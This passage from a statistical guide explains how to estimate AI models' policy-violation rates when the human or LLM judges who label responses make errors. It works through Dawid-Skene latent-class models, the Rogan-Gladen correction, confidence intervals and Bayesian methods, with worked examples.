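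A majority vote works well when the raters are accurate, their errors are largely independent and violations are common. If the true rate is 10%, a vote of three independent hypothetical raters would estimate it almost exactly. If the true rate is 0.1%, the same vote would give 0.8%, eight times the true rate, because the vote still has a false-positive rate of 0.7%. A vote of five such raters would still give twice the true rate.

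An imperfect panel can still reveal large differences between models. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B labelled 17,888 responses to harmful requests and all agreed on 96.1% of them. Each flagged between 17.7% and 18.9% of the responses, and using the majority label instead of Claude's changed individual results by at most one or two percentage points. The choice between one judge and three hardly mattered because the differences under study were several tens of points.

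A unanimous panel can still be wrong, so a panel needs a calibration set as much as a single judge does. An evaluator can treat the panel and its voting rule as one rater and measure its sensitivity and false-positive rate from the final labels. These rates already include the mistakes that the judges share. To calculate them from each judge's separate scores, the evaluator would also need to know how the judges' errors overlap.

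## How can raters' error rates be estimated without an answer key?

A calibration set is expensive because experts have to label every response in it. Since the 1970s, statisticians have developed cheaper methods that estimate raters' errors from the raters' own labels. The main tool is the latent-class model, which assumes that every response has a true label that nobody observes. The model estimates the true labels together with each rater's sensitivity and specificity, based on how the raters agree and disagree. For example, if one of three raters often flags responses that the other two pass, the model will usually give that rater a higher false-positive rate.

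### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

The standard model comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which developed it for medical records, where doctors may answer the same question about a patient differently and nobody knows the right answer. In the paper's example, five anaesthetists read a form about each of 45 patients and graded, on a four-point scale, the patient's health before an operation. The first anaesthetist graded every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient received seven grades.

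The model's unknowns are the prevalence of each true grade among the patients and an error table for each anaesthetist, which gives the probability of every possible grade for a patient whose true grade is 1, 2, 3 or 4. There are 63 unknowns to estimate from 315 grades. The model also assumes that the anaesthetists' mistakes are independent of each other given the patient's true grade.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted the model to the same data with their software package. They estimated that the first anaesthetist gives grade 1 to 86% of patients whose true grade is 1, and grade 2 to 10% of them. For all five anaesthetists, most mistakes were off by one grade. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model put almost all the probability on one grade. One of the other five patients had a 61% probability of being grade 2 and a 39% probability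 of being grade 1.

For violation labels there are only two possible answers, so each rater's error table shrinks to a sensitivity and a specificity.

### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the labels that the raters actually produced. For a single response it needs two products:

- A is the probability of the observed labels if the response is a violation. It multiplies together the sensitivity of every rater who flagged the response and the false-negative rate of every rater who passed it.
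- B is the probability of the same labels if the response is acceptable. It multiplies the false-positive rate of every rater who flagged it and the specificity of every rater who passed it.

The likelihood of one response's labels is then

true rate × A + (1 − true rate) × B,

and the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these terms over all responses. Multiplying the raters' probabilities together is only valid under conditional independence. Fitting the model means finding the true rate, sensitivities and specificities that make the likelihood as large as possible.

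### Two steps, repeated

Knowing the true labels would make it easy to estimate the error rates, and vice versa. The expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between estimating each from the other.

The expectation step takes the current estimates and calculates each response's posterior probability, which is the probability that it is a violation given its labels:

posterior = true rate × A / (true rate × A + (1 − true rate) × B).

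Suppose that three raters each have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 5%, and that two of them flag a response while the third passes it. The probability of these labels is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.108, if the response is a violation, and 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0024, if it is acceptable. If the true violation rate is 10%, the posterior probability that the response is a violation is 0.84. If the true rate is 1%, that probability falls to 0.32, because there are 99 acceptable responses for every violation and most responses with these labels are therefore acceptable.

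Each label changes the odds of a violation by a fixed factor. A constructed rater flags 85% of violations and 5% of acceptable responses, so a flag multiplies the odds by 17 (0.85/0.05) and a pass divides them by about 6 (0.95/0.15). If a rater flags violations and acceptable responses at the same rate, the factor is 1 and the labels have no effect on the odds. A biased rater can still be useful. For example, if a rater flags 99% of violations but also half of the acceptable responses, a flag only doubles the odds, while a pass divides them by 50.

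The most probable label under the model can therefore differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two weak raters choose the category that applies to 20% of items and a stronger rater chooses the other category. The posterior probability that the majority is right is 0.11.

The maximization step updates the estimates. The new true rate is the mean of the posteriors. A rater's new sensitivity is the sum of the posteriors for the responses the rater flagged, divided by the sum of all the posteriors. The same calculation with one minus each posterior gives the rater's new false-positive rate.

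As an example of a full round, suppose three raters label 1,000 responses, each kind of disagreement is split evenly among them, and the table below gives the numbers of flags. The algorithm needs a starting guess, and a majority vote is a common choice. Here the vote labels 100 responses as violations, of which each rater flagged 87, and 900 as acceptable, of which each rater flagged 43. The starting values are a true rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 87% and a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The expectation step then gives these posteriors:

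| Raters who flagged the response | Responses | Posterior for each | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61 | 0.999 | 60.9 |
| 2 | 39 | 0.83 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 129 | 0.036 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 771 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 98.3 |

The maximization step lowers the estimated true rate to 9.8% and the estimated sensitivity to 85.6%, and raises the estimated false-positive rate to 5.1%. After further rounds, the estimates settle at 9.9%, 84.9% and 5.1%. The counts in the table are almost exactly what three constructed raters would produce at a true rate of 10%, so the algorithm has come close to the right answer without using any reference labels.

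Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as a "slow but sure" way to maximize the likelihood. No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so evaluators usually run it from several starting points.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting labels

Giving each response its more probable label and counting the violations can produce a badly wrong rate, even if the fitted model is exactly right. When the true rate is 1%, a response flagged by two of the three constructed raters has a 0.32 posterior probability of being a violation, so it is labeled "acceptable". Only responses flagged by all three raters count as violations, which gives an estimated rate of 0.6%.

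The mean of the posteriors is 1.0%, which is the true rate. Of 1,000 responses, about ten receive exactly two flags, and on average 3.3 of those ten are violations. Counting violations by each response's more probable label misses all of these, while averaging the posteriors includes them, because each of the ten responses contributes 0.32. At a true rate of 10%, the count happens to be almost right, because the acceptable responses it includes nearly balance the violations it leaves out.

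The same problem affects training datasets. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) recommends training on the probabilities themselves. If a single label is necessary, it recommends drawing one at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the most probable label.

### Enough data for the unknowns

Three raters can produce eight patterns of flags and passes. The shares of the patterns add up to 100%, so the data contain seven free numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, which are the true violation rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Two raters produce only three free numbers, but the model would have five unknowns.

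With two raters, very different explanations therefore fit the same labels exactly. Suppose both flag 7.45% of responses, each flags another 5.55% alone, and both pass the rest. All three rows in this table reproduce those figures, assuming the raters are equally accurate.

| True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of responses that three such raters would all flag |
|---|---|---|---|
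| 7.1% | 100% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 85% | 5% | 6.2% |
| 22.7% | 57% | 0% | 4.3% |

A third rater lets the evaluator tell the three explanations apart, because each predicts a different number of items flagged by all three raters. This works only if the third rater is better or worse than chance, since random flags add no information.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with two raters. Both raters label two populations with different true rates, and the method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both. Each population provides three independent proportions, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns (two true rates and four error rates).

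They tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. It estimated false-negative rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test. An earlier study had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and found false-negative rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively.

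That agreement is encouraging, but it checks only the missed cases. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and Tine tests are both skin tests. If some healthy people reacted to both, the method would have counted them as infected, and a study of confirmed patients could not have revealed the mistake.

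An evaluator of AI systems could have two judges label a set of hard prompts and a sample of ordinary conversations, which have very different violation rates. However, the method assumes that each judge makes errors at the same rate on both sets, which may not be true. That assumption is safer when the sets are similar, but the method's formulas divide by the difference between the sets' reported violation rates, so small sampling errors would then have a large effect on the estimates.

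### The mirror-image solution

Even with enough raters, two sets of values always fit the labels equally well. For the constructed raters at a true rate of 10%, the second set has a true rate of 90%, a sensitivity of 5% and a false-positive rate of 85%, which would mean the raters are nearly always wrong. Statisticians call this label switching, because the model separates the responses into two groups but the labels do not show which group contains the violations.

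The usual remedy is to require every rater to be better than chance, which means a positive Youden's J. Hui and Walter impose this condition on the standard test, and Han and colleagues build it into their model for every rater. Starting the algorithm from a majority vote also normally leads to the sensible solution. Both remedies depend on raters being right more often than wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model cannot distinguish true answers from false ones if too many raters deliberately answer wrongly, although they found no sign of this in their data.

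### What happens when raters share mistakes

In the previous section's example of misleading responses, 5% of the acceptable responses look like violations, and majority voting among three raters gave a violation rate of 5.4% when the true rate was 1%. The Dawid-Skene model does no better when fitted to the same labels. It estimates a violation rate of 5.9%, a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

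The model sorts responses into two groups by how often raters flag them. Raters flag real violations 85% of the time, misleading responses that aren't violations 80% of the time, and everything else about 1% of the time, so the model puts the violations and the misleading responses in one group. It then counts most of the raters' false flags as correct, which makes the raters look much more accurate than they are.

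The data would not reveal the problem. With three raters, the model has seven unknowns to fit seven free numbers in the data, so it can reproduce the observed patterns exactly, leaving no discrepancy to test. A fourth rater would give 15 free numbers for nine unknowns but would hardly help. The wrong model predicts that all four raters would flag 25.5 of every 1,000 responses, and the actual figure would also be 25.5.

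Near-duplicate judges cause a different failure. Suppose an evaluator uses one constructed rater and two copies of another, and the copies always give the same label. If the true violation rate is 1%, the model's estimate is 5.8%, the share of responses that the copies flag. The copies' estimated error rate is zero, while the third rater, who is exactly as accurate as they are, is estimated to miss 83% of violations. Real judges are seldom exact copies, but Kohli found that rewording a judge's prompt left the correlation between errors almost unchanged, so judges that differ only in prompt wording come close.

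Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which a model that assumes judges err independently is wrong even though it has every judge's exact error rates. Two judges with similar training and prompts nearly always agree, and a third usually differs from them. If half of all items are violations, and one of the similar judges passes an item that the other two judges flag, the model gives a 96.8% probability that the item is a violation, while the correct probability is 3.8%. The example is extreme, because the two similar judges flag more than 90% of acceptable items and less than 30% of violations.

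Tests on real panels also show that the Dawid-Skene model's confidence can be misplaced. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) ran panels of 5 to 17 language models on five benchmarks with known answers, covering preferences between responses, false statements, multiple-choice questions and instruction following. The majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. In the half of items the Dawid-Skene model was most certain about, the majority was still wrong 9% of the time on the best benchmark and 27% on the worst. On the smallest benchmark, with 200 items, the majority's error rate was 20% in that half and 21% overall.

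### Priors

In a Bayesian version of the model, an evaluator can use a prior to add information from outside the data, such as that raters are probably fairly accurate or that violations are probably rare. The prior also keeps an estimate from reaching 0% or 100% after a handful of labels. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical variant that pulls each rater's error rates toward the average of all raters, and report that it generally predicts better than the original model.

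When data are scarce, however, the prior can determine the result. In the anaesthetists' data, grade 4 was the most probable grade for only one of the 45 patients (2%), but the package estimated its prevalence at 7.5%. Most of the gap comes from the default prior, which has the same effect as adding three imaginary patients to every grade.

The same default would distort a low violation rate. If one response in 100 were a violation and the model identified it perfectly, the estimated violation rate would be 3.8% instead of 1%. With 10 violations in 1,000 responses, it would be 1.3%. The default prior for error rates acts like eight imaginary labels per category, of which 60% are correct. Because violations are rare, this prior affects sensitivity most. With 10 violations, a judge that caught 85% would appear to catch about 74%.

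### Harder and easier items

Another correction is to allow some responses to be harder to judge than others. Han and colleagues adapt the models statisticians use to analyse school tests. In their simplest version, the log-odds of a correct label equal the rater's ability minus the response's difficulty, and each rater has one ability for violations and another for acceptable responses. A hard response makes every rater more likely to err, so the model allows for some shared mistakes. Fuller versions add a probability of guessing correctly and a measure of how sharply each response separates good raters from poor ones.

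One study tested its models on thousands of dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early tooth decay, and on pairs of sentences labelled by crowd workers. It fitted each model, used it to generate artificial datasets, and checked whether these resembled the real one, for example in how many items received each number of positive votes. The Dawid-Skene model failed this test, and only models that included item difficulty and separate rater abilities for positive and negative items passed. The test was possible for the X-rays because five raters give 31 independent vote-pattern frequencies, while the Dawid-Skene model has only 11 unknowns.

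A difficulty model adds an unknown for every response, and a few labels per response are not enough to estimate it. The model therefore relies on a prior, and Han and colleagues assume that most difficulties lie within one or two units of average. For a rater who is normally right 99% of the time to be right only 20% of the time on the misleading responses, the difficulty of those responses would have to be about six. The prior makes that so improbable that the model would probably still classify them as violations. It works better for responses on which raters are unsure than for ones that mislead most raters.

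### Modelling the dependence directly

Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an Ising model, which has a term for each judge's tendency to flag and a coupling for each pair of judges. The coupling is positive if the two judges tend to flag together. When two strongly coupled judges agree, their agreement counts as less than two separate pieces of evidence. The couplings can be the same for violations and acceptable responses or differ between the two.

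They compared both versions with voting on three tasks, using six judges that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The methods learned from between 1,000 and 3,000 items without reference labels. The table shows the share of items each method labelled correctly.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
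|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Estimating reliability gained only one to three points over a plain majority vote, and modelling the dependence gained another seven or eight with different couplings. The toxicity result is the closest to safety work, but the researchers sampled equally from four levels of toxicity, so around half of the comments were toxic. The comparison therefore does not show how the method performs when violations are rare. It also measures the accuracy of individual labels, which can improve without giving a better estimate of the rate.

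Including couplings between judges requires more judges. If the couplings differ between the two classes, three judges give only seven free numbers for 13 unknowns, and it takes five judges for the two counts to match. If both classes have the same couplings, the counts match at four judges. The experiment's six judges give 63 free numbers, compared with 43 unknowns if the couplings differ and 28 if they are the same.

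Adding couplings would not solve the problem of the misleading responses. The independence model is an Ising model with every coupling set to zero, and it already fits those labels almost perfectly with an estimated rate of 5.9%. An Ising model could also fit them with the correct rate of 1% if it made the judges' labels strongly dependent on one another for acceptable responses. The labels would therefore provide almost no basis for choosing between the two rates.

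### Small evaluation sets

The models also need enough items. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested this with ratings mostly on five-point scales. The Dawid-Skene model gives each judge a separate error table, so a panel of five judges on a five-point scale has 125 table entries. When the set shrank from 1,600 items to 50, the share of table entries with fewer than five observations rose from 25% to 86%. Ahn's alternative model, also called AGORA, gives each judge one measure of reliability and a set of thresholds for using the scale, for a total of 25 values.

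The next table shows how closely each method's ranking of items matched a human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open models, and the benchmarks cover news summaries, dialogue and translation.

| Benchmark | Items | Average of the judges | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| SummEval | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
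| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| WMT22 | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

On the full sets, the Dawid-Skene model beat a simple average on every benchmark. With 50 items, its advantage nearly disappeared on SummEval and reversed on WMT22, and on 30 other randomly chosen panels it did worse than the simple average on all three benchmarks. The model was more useful when some judges were very poor. After Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the simple average's score on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while the Dawid-Skene model's score fell only to 0.469 and AGORA's stayed above 0.54.

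Violation labels require estimating far fewer values, since each judge has two error rates instead of a table of 25 entries. But data is still scarce when violations are rare. In 1,000 responses with a true rate of 1%, only the 10 violations provide information about a judge's sensitivity. Even if an evaluator knew which 10 they were, an estimated sensitivity of 85% would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

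Older comparisons used many more labels per item. Passonneau and Carpenter asked crowd workers which dictionary sense a word had, collecting up to 25 labels per sentence on roughly 1,000 sentences for each of 45 words. For 42 of the words, the Dawid-Skene model gave 80% of its labels a probability above 0.99. The crowd's labels cost 33 cents per sentence, compared with 70 cents for a single label from a trained student. The model also estimated the frequency of the most common sense of the verb "add" at 51%, well below both the crowd's majority vote and the trained students' figure.

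That study had no independent answer key, so the 0.99 is the model's own confidence. Passonneau and Carpenter left out item difficulty to keep the model simple. They acknowledge that including it would have been more realistic and would have widened the margins on the workers' error rates.

### Adding a few reference labels

Reference labels add information that the raters' labels lack. Carpenter (2011) extended the Dawid-Skene model to use them in a project where crowd workers judged whether documents were relevant to a topic. The expectation-maximization algorithm fixes the posterior at 1 or 0 for each response with a reference label and calculates the other posteriors as before. The known labels also show which group contains the violations, which removes the mirror-image solution.

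A few reference labels can expose a failure that can't be detected from the raters' labels alone. In the example with misleading responses, all three raters flag about 31 of every 1,000 responses. The fitted model gives each of these a probability above 99.99% of being a violation, but only about six are. An expert who read ten of these unanimously flagged responses would probably find about two violations.

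The expert's labels would improve the model's estimate, but the model would still assume that each rater has a single false-positive rate for all acceptable responses. The actual rate is 80% for the misleading ones and about 1% for the others. Treating the whole panel as one rater and measuring its error rates against reference labels avoids the assumption that raters err independently.

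## How is a rate corrected when the raters' error rates are known?

An evaluator who has measured a rater's errors against reference labels can largely undo their effect on the reported rate. The reported rate equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true rate, and solving that equation for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / J.

The subtraction removes the flags that the rater would produce even if no response broke the policy. The division scales up what is left, because each percentage point of true violations adds only J percentage points to the reported rate.

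Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of how common the disease is, and they showed how to adjust it.

### Raters no better than chance

Rogan and Gladen also said that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, which is the same as having a positive J (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). A positive result then makes disease more probable than it was before the test.

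If J is zero, the reported rate equals the false-positive rate whatever the true rate is. A rater that flags 30% of violations and 30% of acceptable responses will report a 30% violation rate whether the model never breaks the policy or always does. The correction then divides zero by zero, and collecting more data does not help.

A J slightly above zero is nearly as bad in practice as a J of zero. Fiedler measured a J of 0.09 for one judge on one subject, and dividing by 0.09 turns an uncertainty of one point in the reported rate into about 11 points in the corrected rate.

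The formula works even for a rater that is worse than chance. Suppose a judge mixes up its labels and flags 5% of violations and 85% of acceptable responses. At a true rate of 10%, it flags 77% of all responses, and the formula gives (0.77 − 0.85) / (−0.80) = 10%. Edwards and colleagues tested true rates from 10% to 90% and found that the formula recovered the right answer for every combination of sensitivity and specificity except those with a J of zero.

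### A worked example

Suppose raters flag 130 of 2,000 responses from a new model, a reported rate of 6.5%. The calibration set contains 200 known violations, of which the raters flagged 170, and 400 responses known to be acceptable, of which they flagged 20. Sensitivity is therefore 85%, the false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.80. These are the constructed rater's error rates, except that the evaluator now knows them only from a limited sample. The corrected rate is

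(0.065 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.019, or 1.9%.

A rate of 1.9% means about 37.5 violations in 2,000 responses. The raters would catch about 32 of them and wrongly flag about 98 of the other responses, for a total of 130, which matches the number they flagged.

The corrected rate is less than a third of the reported one, and it depends on the 20 false flags in the calibration set. If the raters had wrongly flagged 26 of the 400 acceptable responses, the false-positive rate would be 6.5% and the corrected rate would be zero. If they had wrongly flagged 14, the corrected rate would be 3.7%. A count that averages 20 typically varies by four or five from one sample to the next, so chance alone could account for much of that range.

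### Where the uncertainty comes from

Rogan and Gladen gave a formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error. It has three terms, one for each quantity that the evaluator had to estimate:

variance = (A + B + C) / J²

- A = reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / number of responses labelled
- B = (1 − corrected rate)² × false-positive rate × specificity / number of known acceptable responses
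- C = (corrected rate)² × sensitivity × false-negative rate / number of known violations

The uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from ordinary sampling error in the reported rate, uncertainty in the false-positive rate, and uncertainty in the sensitivity. When violations are rare, the uncertainty in the false-positive rate has a weight close to one, because nearly every response is acceptable and could be falsely flagged. The uncertainty in the sensitivity has a weight close to zero, because sensitivity matters only for the few violations.

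| Term | Value in the example | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| A: sampling of the 2,000 responses | 0.0000304 | 21% |
| B: uncertain false-positive rate | 0.0001143 | 79% |
| C: uncertain sensitivity | 0.0000002 | 0.2% |

The three terms add up to 0.000145. Dividing by J², which is 0.64, gives a variance of 0.000226 and a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which gives 1.9% plus or minus 2.9 points. It runs from below zero to 4.8%, so the data are compatible with a model that never breaks the policy.

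An evaluator who treated the measured error rates as exact would keep only term A and get an interval from 0.5% to 3.2%, which wrongly appears to rule out zero. The uncorrected rate has an even narrower interval, from 5.4% to 7.6%, which does not contain the corrected estimate.

The shares in the table show that more known acceptable responses would narrow the margin most. With 4,000 of them instead of 400, and the same false-positive rate, the margin would fall from 2.9 to 1.6 points, and the interval of 0.3% to 3.5% would exclude zero. Labelling 20,000 responses instead of 2,000 would narrow the margin only to 2.7 points, and more known violations would barely change it.

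Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same weakness. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, or 5.3%. A separate validation study of the same kind of test found 208 positives among 221 infected women and one among 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and about 80% of the variance again came from the false-positive rate. One fewer false positive in the validation study would have raised the corrected prevalence to 5.7%, and one more would have lowered it to about −1%.

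The uncertain false-positive rate matters much less in a comparison between two models. Suppose the same raters flag 150 of 2,000 responses from a second model, which gives a corrected rate of 3.1%. If the raters err at the same rates on both models, any mistake in the estimated false-positive rate shifts both corrected rates by about the same amount. The corrected rates differ by 1.25 points, with a margin of about 2.0 points. An evaluator who combined the two standard errors as if the estimates were independent would get a margin of 4.2 points and miss real differences between models.

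### The adjusted interval

The simple interval assumes that each estimated proportion follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a count is small. For example, if a rater makes no false flags on 30 acceptable responses, its estimated false-positive rate is zero, and the interval includes no uncertainty about that estimate.

Lang and Reiczigel published a fix for the interval in 2014, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. The evaluator adds one imaginary flag and one imaginary pass to the known violations, the same to the known acceptable responses, and about two of each to the new responses. The evaluator then recomputes everything with these added counts, shifts the centre of the interval slightly to allow for the uncertain error rates, and cuts off any part below 0% or above 100%.

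In the worked example, the adjustment gives a false-positive rate of 21 out of 402, a sensitivity of 171 out of 202 and a reported rate of 6.6%. The centre of the interval moves from 1.9% to 1.6%, and the interval runs from 0 to 4.6%. This is close to the simple interval because the reference sets, with 400 and 200 labels, are already reasonably large. For the rater with no false flags on 30 responses, the adjusted false-positive rate would be 1 out of 32, or 3.1%, instead of zero.

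Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in simulations with the same example judge, whose break-even rate is 25%. For each of 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, they simulated 10,000 evaluations, each with 1,000 responses and 200 reference labels. An interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values near the judge's break-even rate. The adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 values.

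Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. They used about a million artificial data sets, with sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 100% and between 50 and 5,000 reference labels for each. Four older intervals, including the simple one from the 1978 paper, contained the true rate much less often than 95% of the time. Three of these four treat the error rates as exact. The Lang-Reiczigel interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, sometimes slightly more. But the true rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, so only about one in twenty scenarios had a true rate below 5%, where most published violation rates lie.

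Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. They treated the votes as the truth, used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and estimated the win rates of six models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. In each of 100 trials, they used a random tenth of the votes for calibration. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The adjusted intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

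Those intervals were 18 to 27 points long. A single corrected evaluation would therefore estimate GPT-4's win rate only to within about 10 points either way, which is too imprecise to rank models of similar quality. The trial also favoured the method, since the calibration votes came from the same pool as the test votes. Evaluators often reuse error rates measured on a different set of responses, a problem that a later section covers.

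### Dividing the reference labels

Evaluators can sometimes choose how many known violations and how many known acceptable responses to put in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of reference labels so that the interval is as short as possible. With violations as the positive label, it becomes

known violations / known acceptable responses ≈ reported rate / (1 − reported rate) × √(false-negative rate / false-positive rate).

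The evaluator doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about 10 responses from each class, estimate the ratio of the two error rates, and then collect the remaining labels in the proportions the rule gives. In their simulations, this produced shorter intervals than an equal split.

In the worked example, the reported rate of 6.5% and error rates of 15% and 5% give a ratio of 0.12 reference labels on violations for each one on acceptable responses. Of 600 reference labels, 64 would go to violations and 536 to acceptable responses, instead of 200 and 400. This would reduce the margin of error from 2.9 to 2.6 percentage points.

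The rule uses the reported rate in place of the true rate, so it is an approximation that works best when the rater makes few errors. In the example, the reported rate is more than three times the corrected one, so the rule still assigns too many labels to violations. The variance formula gives the best split as about 18 violations and 582 acceptable responses, but that split would shorten the margin by less than 0.1 points. A sensitivity estimated from 18 violations would also be too rough for correcting the rate of a later model that violates often, so the rule's larger number of violations is safer.

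Even with a good split, measuring a low rate takes many responses whose correct labels are known. To measure a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, an evaluator using the constructed rater would need about 11,000 known acceptable responses, even if the rater could label an unlimited number of other responses. If the rater's specificity were 99% instead of 95%, about 2,100 would be enough.

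### Whether to use the judge at all

An evaluator can also estimate the violation rate directly from reference labels. If experts label a random sample of the new model's responses, the uncorrected share they label as violations is an unbiased estimate, so the evaluator should check that using the judge improves on it.

Lee and colleagues compared estimating the violation rate directly from random reference labels with using the same labels to correct a judge's estimate, assuming an unlimited supply of judge labels. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both classes, the corrected estimate has the smaller variance only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. At a true rate of 1%, the judge needs about 99% accuracy on both classes to match the variance of direct labelling. Below about 85% accuracy, direct labelling has the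 smaller variance at every true rate.

Collot and colleagues checked the first Meta judge against 1,000 reference labels. If the judge labelled 100,000 similar responses, the corrected rate would be 8.3%, plus or minus 3.6 points. If the 1,000 responses were a random sample, the reference labels alone would give the same rate with about half the margin, plus or minus 1.7 points.

The correction is more useful if the evaluator can reuse one calibration set for many models, because they then pay for the reference labels only once. The next section covers prediction-powered inference, which combines the judge's labels with direct labelling.

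### Estimates below zero

If the reported rate is lower than the measured false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. Suppose the raters in the worked example had flagged 80 responses instead of 130. The reported rate would be 4% and the corrected rate would be (0.04 − 0.05) / 0.80, or −1.25%. A model's true violation rate can't be negative, but the calculation is correct. The simple interval runs from −4.2% to 1.7%, so the result is consistent with a true rate of zero or 1%.

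Corrected estimates often fall below 0% when violations are rare. With 2,000 responses and the same 600 reference labels, a model with a true rate of 1% would get a negative estimate about a quarter of the time. In the simulations by Flor and colleagues, 4% of estimates fell below 0% or above 100%. This share was smaller because few of the simulated true rates were near 0% or 100%.

Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero. A reader who sees "0%" may conclude that the model is very safe, when the evaluator has only found that the rater's false flags could explain every flag. The estimate of −1.25% is compatible with a true rate of 1.7%, so the upper end of the interval is more informative than the zero.

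Truncation also biases averages. For a model that never breaks the policy, the untruncated estimates in this set-up would average zero. After truncation they would average about 0.6%, because negative errors would no longer offset positive ones. An evaluator averaging corrected rates over languages, policy areas or model versions should keep the negative values until the average is computed.

A strongly negative estimate may also mean that the error rates are wrong for these responses. If the raters had flagged only 40 of the 2,000 responses, the corrected rate would be −3.75%, and chance would produce an estimate that low well under 1% of the time. More likely, the acceptable responses in the calibration set were unusually easy to mistake for violations. Correcting OpenAI's 0.056% harassment figure for GPT-5.5 with the error rates that JADES had on jailbreak responses would give about −4.4%,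 so those error rates cannot apply to OpenAI's labelling system in ordinary use. Truncating the estimate to zero would hide this mismatch.

Flor and colleagues advise against adjusting in such cases before checking whether the error rates are reliable and relevant. They mention an Australian survey of a stomach bacterium that reported only the share of positive tests. Correcting for the test's error rates would have given negative prevalences in two age groups. Ausvet's online calculator handles the problem well by printing "<0" instead of a number, with a note that the result is inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

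### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian model avoids negative estimates by allowing only true rates between 0% and 100%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, describe one with three unknowns: the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Applied to violation labels, the model uses three counts. The number of flags on new responses depends on all three unknowns, through the formula for the reported rate. In the calibration set, the number of violations that raters flag depends only on the sensitivity, and the number of acceptable responses that they pass depends only on the specificity.

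The simplest version starts by treating every value of each unknown from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Software then draws many combinations of the three unknowns, in proportion to how well each one fits the counts. The true rates in these draws form the posterior distribution, and the shortest range that contains 95% of them is the 95% interval. This interval already reflects the uncertainty in the error rates.

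For the worked example, this model gives an average of about 2% and an interval from 0 to roughly 4%. With 80 flags instead of 130, the classical estimate is −1.25%, while this model gives an interval from 0 to a little under 2%.

Gelman and Carpenter applied the model to a disputed survey from April 2020. Researchers had tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, the researchers reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. Earlier trials of the test had produced 2 false positives in 401 uninfected samples and detected 103 of 122 infected ones. Using these counts, Gelman and Carpenter got an interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate. The interval includes 0 because 2 false positives in 401 samples is consistent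 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which would be enough to explain every positive result in the survey.

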